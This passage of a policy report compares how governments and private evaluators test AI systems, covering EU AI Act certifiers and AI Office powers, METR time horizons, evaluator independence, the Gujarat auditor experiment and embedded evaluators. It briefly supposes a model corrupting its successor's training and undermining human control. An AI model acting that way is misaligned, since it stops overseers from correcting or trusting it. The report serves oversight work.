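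A committee could deal with this by specifying how to measure and report the gaps, and leaving legislators and courts to set the limits. But a vendor with a wide gap might still be able to claim that it followed the standard. The Commission can also write its own specifications if a standard does too little to protect fundamental rights. The Commission is the right body to make the decision, provided it has enough expertise to recognise a value judgement expressed as a formula.

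### The certifiers and the new dates

Certifiers must be designated under the AI Act itself before they can act as its notified bodies, according to *Notification*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. In May 2026 Team-NB, an association of Europe's medical device certifiers, warned that designation might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for governments to approve certifiers and for certifiers to assess products. Team-NB has an interest in the matter, but its warning is credible because Europe had a shortage of device certifiers after the last reform.

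The Omnibus makes designation easier in three ways:

- A certifier can make a single application to cover the AI Act and the product laws it already works under, where those laws provide for this.
- Its designation will use codes for products and technologies. A certifier of the hospital assistant would need one code for medical devices and another for generative AI, which should stop a specialist in X-ray software from certifying chatbots without further checks.
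- Existing device certifiers may assess AI under certain conditions before they receive their new designation, but must apply for it by 28 January 2028.

The third measure could leave a vendor without a certifier just as it needs one. The preamble to the Omnibus describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the rules for devices take effect. The article sets only a deadline for certifiers to apply and doesn't make clear whether they may continue while their applications are pending.

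The new dates give vendors of recruitment and biometric systems 16 more months and device makers another year. A vendor that sells the first copy of its recruitment tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Systems for other buyers have no final date, which gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid improvements that would count as a significant change. It would have been better to give all old products a final date.

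### The AI Office can demand a model

For general-purpose models, the EU relies less on certifiers. Its rules are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

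The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the EU's AI Office to test a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The office may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel's independent experts may carry out the evaluations too, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

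The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the computers it runs on. This access can be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging to keep the test questions secret. UK AISI and NIST's centre need developers' consent for this kind of access to closed models.

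The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an expert who has had such a contract. This is probably necessary, since many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Developers can object to an expert but cannot choose a replacement.

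If a test or other evidence reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The AI Office also takes responsibility for any third-party assessment of many high-risk products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including a commercial face-recognition system. The office must give the testing to a notified body, which acts for the Commission. The vendor pays the notified body but applies to the Commission, so it can't look for a lenient certifier. This arrangement would not cover the hospital assistant, because the Omnibus excludes medical devices.

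### Buying the expertise

The AI Office also seeks contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess risks from general-purpose models, according to the tender notice, reposted as the European Commission's *Belgija*. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission opened the €9 million tender in 2025, divided into six lots. Five lots concern specific dangers, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

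A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI (2026) says the group will spend three years describing how AI could be misused for such weapons, developing tests and assessing frontier models. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors will add expertise on weapons, threats and test engineering.

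This lets a small office use specialists it might never be able to hire. But if all six contracts last three years, €9 million averages €3 million a year, or €500,000 per contract. That could pay for useful benchmarks, but probably not for repeated, expert-led tests of every new frontier model. The office also needs enough of its own staff to notice when a contractor's test is weak. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

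### Evaluators hired by developers

Developers can show that they meet their obligations by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or they can comply in another way. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity. For models with systemic risk, it provides for evaluations by qualified outsiders in addition to the developer's own risk assessment. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) makes clear that these evaluators, whom the developer engages, are separate from the experts the Commission appoints.

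The AI Office wants to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need expertise in the relevant risk and skill in testing models, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. The participants asked for clearer criteria on financial independence, which may be the hardest part to settle because the developer pays the evaluator.

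A scoring system would bring the office close to approving private evaluators, as Singapore does. A developer could learn more from scores than from a pass, because an evaluator might be excellent at biology but inexperienced in cyberattacks. However, as in Singapore, some evaluators may later be scored on criteria they helped to shape, so the office should publish its reasons for each score.

In January 2027 the office will hold another workshop, on evaluators who work inside a developer for a long period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade these evaluators, what they may publish and when a developer may delay or redact their findings. The questions about publication matter most, because an evaluator with excellent access would be of little use to the public if the developer could withhold an unwelcome report indefinitely.

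### What the office has done so far

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

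On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the EU could recall AI models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes his claim that "The AI Act is fully enforced". This was true of the rules for general-purpose models, but the EU had postponed the high-risk rules weeks earlier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by 24 November.

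As of early December, the AI Office does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation of a model. According to the European Commission, the office prefers to start with technical discussions with the developer and to use its formal powers if the discussions fail. Discussions may get a fault fixed sooner than a legal dispute would, and developers have reason to cooperate because the office can demand access to the model. But outsiders can't see what the office asked for in private or whether the developer did it.

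## Comparing capacity and speed

The FDA has the equivalent of about 2,000 full-time staff to review medical devices, while Singapore has accredited five firms to test AI. The table compares the cases and splits a case when the government treats products differently.

| Case | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Money or staff | Evaluators | How often requirements change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
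| Singapore | IMDA and AI Verify Foundation | Private firms or the vendor | Accreditation is free to firms | 5 accredited firms | Accreditation lasts a year; a second kit followed the first after nine months |
| UK, frontier models | UK AISI | UK AISI | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | 1 | Whenever UK AISI chooses |
| UK, other AI | Private firms | Private firms | Customers pay | 524 companies by a broad count, 161 by an earlier one | No professional certificate yet |
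| US government | NIST's centre; the NSA and other agencies for classified cyber tests | The same bodies | $10 million a year for NIST's centre | Mainly 2 | No published schedule |
| California | IVOs, judged against state criteria | IVOs | Clients pay IVOs | None yet | First criteria due by January 2028 |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer; an auditor checks its compliance | Developers pay auditors | No approved list | Audits are annual |
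| US medical devices | Standards bodies and manufacturers | Manufacturers and laboratories; the FDA reviews the results | $682.6 million a year; 2,048 staff | The FDA and 9 private reviewers | Fee agreement renewed every five years |
| EU medical devices | Standards bodies and manufacturers | Manufacturers; notified bodies check | Manufacturers pay | About 50 notified bodies | Certificates renewed every five years |
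| EU AI Act, high-risk products | CEN and CENELEC | Vendors or notified bodies | Vendors pay | Designation may start in 2027 | The first standard took about three years |
| EU AI Act, frontier models | AI Office, contractors and developers | The same bodies, and evaluators hired by developers | €9 million in contracts | The AI Office and contractors for six subjects | No fixed schedule |

The FDA is so large partly because device companies must pay its fees. UK AISI and NIST's centre have no such fees and rely on government funding. Europe's notified bodies also have customers who must use them, but when the EU made its rules stricter, there were too few of these certifiers and a long queue formed.

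Some of these figures can't be ranked. The FDA's money mostly pays people to examine evidence manufacturers already collected, whereas UK AISI writes tests, runs them and does research. The figure for NIST's centre leaves out whatever the NSA spends on its classified benchmark. Britain's 524 companies include many that don't independently assess anyone's AI. Two of the FDA's nine private reviewers do nearly all the work.

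The number of completed tests would be a better measure of capacity, but only for comparing tests of the same type of product. Singapore's pilot and Sandbox supported tests of 30 applications in about 15 months, or two a month. Stein and colleagues estimate that red-teaming one frontier model would occupy at least ten people for a month, which is far more work than a typical test in the pilot.

### Can governments hire enough experts?

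American AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the maximum that most federal employees can earn, and senior researchers at least five times as much. These figures come from *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal by the Federation of American Scientists. Federal hiring rules also slow recruitment, and the government can find it difficult to employ researchers who own shares in private companies.

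Britain has partly solved the problem of recruiting technical staff into government. The UK AI Security Institute says it adds a "technical talent allowance" to civil service salaries, and most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. A senior researcher could probably earn far more at an AI company, yet the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas.

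Security vetting may be a harder obstacle to overcome than pay. Lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A biologist who moved from California could soon work on ordinary evaluations but might wait years to see the most sensitive material, and access to that material is one of the main reasons for having a state laboratory.

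For the United States, FAS proposes a new federally funded research centre, which could pay more than the civil service and let its researchers publish. FAS notes that many leading researchers have looked for university jobs despite much lower salaries, because they want more freedom. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS's model for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The American government could probably hire the experts if Congress paid for them, but not quickly, because recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

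Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the government should send in third parties instead. They would investigate incidents, and a few would work inside each major AI company all the time, where they could read internal messages, examine logs and question executives. Leicht gives four reasons:

- **Expertise.** The government lacks the talent for this work, while outside evaluators are at the forefront of their field.
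- **Turf wars.** Several agencies want control of AI policy. If one of them builds a team and then loses the contest, its experts lose their influence too. An outside evaluator could work for whichever agency wins.
- **Trust.** Evaluators already know the companies' safety teams, who might stop talking if NSA officials joined the conversation.
- **Intrusion.** Permanent access to a private company's daily work is too much power to give officials directly.

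The plan would not need a new law at first. The White House would ask companies for access, and Leicht expects them to agree because they don't want to risk the consequences of refusing.

The argument about turf wars is persuasive. NIST's centre has had three names, and in 2026 it lost two directors within months. An outside evaluator would be less exposed to such changes. The argument about expertise is weaker because very few organisations have the expertise needed. Leicht admits that the field is "not quite an ecosystem yet", and names only METR as close to able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research some way behind.

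METR is short of capacity. It measures some new models late and skips others, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to its own employees', but the team had only six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The same organisations also keep reappearing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio as another of the company's evaluators, and SecureBio is also part of the group that won the EU's contract on weapons. UK AISI chose METR to review its July accident. Adding up the evaluators available to each government would therefore count some of them several times.

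A lack of money also limits capacity. Many evaluators are small, and the donations that have sustained the field are unpredictable and too small for it to grow, according to Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). They propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A company that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million, five times the annual budget of NIST's centre.

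More money would not guarantee access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Other evaluators can't learn from the redacted evidence, so this kind of access does less to increase the field's capacity than open research would. Public laboratories can depend on developers too. HM Treasury announced a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

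The supply of private evaluators depends on the product. The Singapore pilot found 16 specialist firms for applications like the hospital assistant, so a government has little need to hire its own testers for such products. For frontier models, public laboratories and private evaluators compete for the same small group of people. Official recognition could attract more researchers to evaluation, as Leicht hopes, but training them would take time. Leicht concedes that the government would also need some experts of its own to judge the evaluators' work.

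AI has not yet removed the shortage of people who can write tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How quickly models outgrow a test

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, gives a rough idea of how quickly tests for frontier models become too easy. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people as they do them. It gives the same tasks to a model, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is:

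P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person ten hours, though the model might finish them in minutes.

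*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the time horizon of leading models at around 50 minutes in March 2025 and estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

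At that pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(months / 3.6). The table applies this formula to four periods from the cases and also shows results for the older estimate of seven months.

| Period | Months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accreditation in Singapore | 12 | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| From the signing of SB 813 to the January 2028 deadline for its criteria | 15.75 | 21-fold | 5-fold |
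| Setting up a federally funded research centre | 18 | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| From the signing of California's two laws to the January 2029 registry date | 27.75 | 210-fold | 16-fold |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. A 210-fold increase from 27 hours would give a horizon of nearly three working years, and METR could hardly time enough people on tasks that long. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If the true doubling time were 10% longer than 3.6 months, the increase would be about 130-fold, and if it were 10% shorter, the increase would be about 380-fold.

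The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. For AI models, going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026).

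The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's measure with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections. A test based on messy, realistic work might therefore stay useful longer than METR's tasks.

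Time horizons measured at 50% reliability are little help in judging the hospital assistant, which must be right far more often than that. METR explains that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would require many more tasks, and that those tasks would have to be very short.

### What goes out of date first

The layers of a testing scheme become outdated at different rates. The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates for frontier models, based on only a few examples.

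| Layer | Example | Useful life | Who can update it fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | A collection of hacking tasks | Months | A state laboratory or a specialist evaluator |
| Testing method | How to let an AI agent use tools safely during a test | One to two years | A laboratory for its own tests; an agency that publishes guidelines for everyone else's |
| Competence requirement | Evaluators must be able to test agents | A few years | An accreditation body with short renewal periods |
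| Outcome written in law | No model may help cause mass casualties | Decades | A legislature, though it rarely needs to |

Test sets become outdated fastest. By late 2025, models could complete many of METR's original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR released a larger set in January 2026, but the newest models still failed relatively few of the tasks (METR, 2026).

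*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher's account, describes how the new set of tasks was nearly exhausted about five weeks later. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it completes to find the limit of its ability. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks.

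The hospital assistant's dosing questions remain useful even after the assistant answers them all correctly, because they check whether it meets a minimum standard. Repeating the test after an update can still reveal a new fault. The hospital would need new questions when medical guidelines changed, or if the vendor might have trained the assistant on the old ones. A standards body or a private firm therefore has much more time to revise such a test than an evaluator of frontier models has.

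Testing methods last longer than the tasks because testers can reuse them with new ones. METR has kept its basic method since March 2025 while replacing the tasks, and UK AISI's Inspect dates from 2024. But a method can become unsafe as well as uninformative, as UK AISI's cyber tests with open internet access did.

IMDA took eight months to get its Starter Kit from first draft to version 1.0, whereas the first European standard under the AI Act took about three years from the Commission's request to legal effect. A standard should therefore cover the stable parts of testing, such as how to report uncertainty, and leave the test questions to someone who can replace them within weeks.

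Some skills, such as designing a fair comparison and keeping good records, rarely go out of date. The current edition of ISO/IEC 17025, which covers such basic requirements for laboratories, dates from 2017. Other skills, such as testing AI agents, become necessary when a new type of product appears. Singapore's annual renewal lets the accreditation body add these newer skills to its requirements without a new law, though a year is still a long time for a firm that tests frontier models.

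Laws can last for decades if they describe harm directly. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk, based on casualties and damage, will mean the same thing however capable models become. Its threshold for training computation will become outdated much sooner as training methods improve. A legislature could keep the definition of harm in the statute and let an agency adjust the threshold.

California could do something similar for tests, because each IVO proposes its own benchmarks. The state's criteria could require IVOs to explain when and how they would replace a benchmark, much as the FDA can approve a plan for future changes to a device. The tests could then change several times before 2029 without an amendment to the law. The state would still need staff who could tell whether an IVO's new test was better than the old one.

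## Comparing independence: who chooses, pays and can silence the evaluator

An evaluator with enough staff and up-to-date tests can still mislead the public if someone with a stake in the result can put pressure on it. This pressure takes three routes:

- **Commercial.** The company under test chooses and pays the evaluator, so an evaluator known for bad news loses business.
- **Informational.** The evaluator needs the company's models, documents and staff to do its work, and the company can offer less of them next time.
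- **Political.** Ministers or officials control the evaluator's budget, its leadership or what it may publish.

The PIP implants and the BMJ's fake hip are examples of commercial pressure, and the missing reports from NIST's centre may be an example of political pressure. Informational pressure is harder to detect. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back might soften a sentence in its report, and outsiders could not tell.

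The ratings below are rough judgements based on each scheme's rules and history.

| Case | Commercial | Informational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's accredited firms | Medium: clients choose and pay, but the foundation can refuse to renew a firm | Medium: the client decides what the firm sees | Medium: the agency behind the scheme also promotes the industry |
| UK AISI | Low: developers don't pay for tests, though some fund its research grants | High: developers can refuse access | Medium: it belongs to a ministry |
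| NIST's centre | Low: taxpayers fund it | High for closed models | High: it lost two directors in 2026 and reports informally to the White House |
| California's IVOs | High: clients choose and pay | High: companies take part voluntarily | Low |
| Illinois auditors | High: developers choose and pay | Medium: auditors have a right to see material, but developers can restrict notes | Low |
| FDA | Low: fees go into a common pool | Low: a company that withholds evidence gets no approval | Medium: the government can cut its staff |
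| EU notified bodies | High: manufacturers choose and pay | Medium: they can refuse a certificate and visit unannounced | Low |
| EU AI Office | Low | Low: it can demand a model | Medium: it belongs to the Commission |

Moving a test from a private firm to a state laboratory mostly replaces pressure from clients with pressure from politicians. Whether developers can put pressure on an evaluator by withholding access to their models depends more on the law than on whether the evaluator is public or private. UK AISI and the EU AI Office are both public bodies, but only the AI Office can require a developer to provide access to a model.

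Politics can also affect private evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. A government could cite such ties to exclude an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, even if concern about the ties is sincere.

Several new American proposals would keep the commercial risk. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that developers would typically select and pay their IVOs under such schemes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026)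 warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from Indian factories. In Gujarat, an industrial state, plants that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant hired. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for new rules, which ran for two years:

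1. Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's pollution readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when about 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so their incentives probably mattered more than their skill or character.

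The plants also cut their average emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest drop that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### What could carry over to AI

Paying evaluators from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. The FDA already collects fees this way, and a fund for AI tests would work much the same for a hospital assistant as for a frontier model.

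Random assignment of evaluators would suit the hospital assistant. Singapore could assign one of its accredited firms to each vendor, provided the firm's scope covered medical chatbots. Random assignment would change little for frontier models because they have too few evaluators. If three organisations can do the work and five developers need it, a lottery would mostly pair the same evaluators and developers again. New pairings would also waste what evaluators had learned about a company's systems, which may take months to understand.

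Rechecking depends on whether a second tester could recognise a false report. Suppose an evaluator gains *G* by pleasing its client, and loses *L* if someone catches it. If *q* is the chance that someone repeats the test and *d* is the chance that the repeat exposes the false report, dishonesty pays when:

G > q × d × L

Suppose a firm would lose $50,000 of future business by failing the hospital assistant. If a public body repeats one test in five, and each repeat would expose a false result 90% of the time, a penalty of about $280,000 is enough to deter the firm. Exclusion from the market could easily cost it that much.

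Now suppose an evaluator of frontier models would lose $5 million of work by displeasing its client. If a second team repeated every test but had only a 10% chance of exposing a false report, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter one, which could be more than the evaluator is worth. Central payment helps because it reduces *G*, the reward for pleasing the client.

The low figure for *d* is a guess, but it reflects a lack of settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Without such methods, two honest teams could disagree, so a dishonest team could pass off its report as a difference of opinion. The technicians in Gujarat, by contrast, could measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit.

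The experiment also relied on a regulator that could punish plants for what the auditors found. If no regulator has similar power over AI developers, better audits might give the public more accurate reports without making the models safer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside frontier developers without official certification. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

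The main reason to let evaluators inside a company is that a test just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while the company is still using a model internally. For example, the model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Whether the company would notice depends partly on its monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't test through the public product. Apollo Research sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound.

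Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced four pilots in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have employee-like access, with company equipment and workspace | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
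| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff have four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm information from employees unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and model versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
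| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff have six weeks with a handful of models and some of the company's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers analyse the inner workings of models | Goodfire plans to publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own pilot, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, which seems right given its main audience. It would be better to count Goodfire as a consultant than as an independent evaluator.

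Critics also object to the limits on conversations. OpenAI's employees can approach Apollo, but unless OpenAI has approved the contact in advance, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive discussion. An employee who thinks managers ignored a warning may be reluctant to say so if managers will hear about it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

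The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious problem. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, the ban could hide the most important results. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to it. That is a useful safeguard, but the committee is part of the wider OpenAI organisation, so a public official with the right to read the full report would be a more independent check.

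### Can an unpaid evaluator be captured?

METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR says it relies on donors, including UK AISI, and has a small contract with the EU AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free model access from developers. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

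These arrangements remove most of the commercial pressure but leave the informational pressure. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

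METR's published work gives some reason for confidence in its independence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have left out.

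Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to judge. The company said they were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say that redactions had affected important evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI, which it calls "meta-transparency". Readers can therefore learn that something is missing, but not whether the missing evidence would make them more or less worried. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who read it might have reached a different conclusion.

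The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has set the field's own standard for independence, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so a company's contract can add to what the standard requires.

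*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also traces how people move between these organisations, their funders and AI companies. Banning anyone with past ties would leave very few evaluators, but it would be practical to bar evaluators from joining a company for a year after evaluating it. California's legislators removed such a rule from AB 1405.

### Frontier AI Auditing

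Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe what a more complete system might look like. They want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to verify developers' claims about safety and security using confidential information. They set out eight design principles:

1. **Risks.** Audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
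2. **The whole company.** A model can cause harm before its release, so auditors should also examine internal use, computing hardware and how managers make decisions.
3. **Levels of assurance.** Each report should make clear how much confidence readers can place in it.
4. **Access.** Auditors should see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff, under strict security.
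5. **Continuous monitoring.** A finding should lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold.
6. **Independence.** Auditors should disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods, and standard contract terms should stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
7. **Rigour.** Auditors should choose their own measures. Companies may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.
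8. **Clarity.** Reports should follow a standard structure. The public may get a redacted version, while boards and sometimes regulators get the full one.

The principle on levels of assurance has its own scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | A starting point for frontier AI generally |
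| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More than AAL-2, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in existing practice. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go further, towards AAL-2, but its first assessment there covered only how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Transluce's six-week review of selected tests looks more like AAL-1. A fraud like PIP's could in principle go undetected in any audit below AAL-4, so a report at those levels does not prove that a developer has been honest.

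The scale would help buyers and regulators because "independently tested" can currently mean anything from an afternoon spent using a chatbot to a month of testing inside the company. But a high level means only that the audit was in-depth, so a developer could advertise an AAL-2 audit even if it found serious problems.

Many of the contributors work for organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, that could win more business from audits. The lead author's institute, AVERI, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. These interests could make the contributors too optimistic about private audits. But their proposals would also restrict auditors. They want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and they call for urgent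 work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an arrangement close to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor could then fail a developer's frontier model without losing that developer's next contract. New auditors could also get work without first building a relationship with a developer, which might help a small field grow.

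The plan has better evidence behind it than any other proposal for AI auditing, because the Gujarat experiment tested assignment and central payment together. It would also fit with Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund for AI assessments, which would have independent managers and clear criteria for who qualifies as an assessor.

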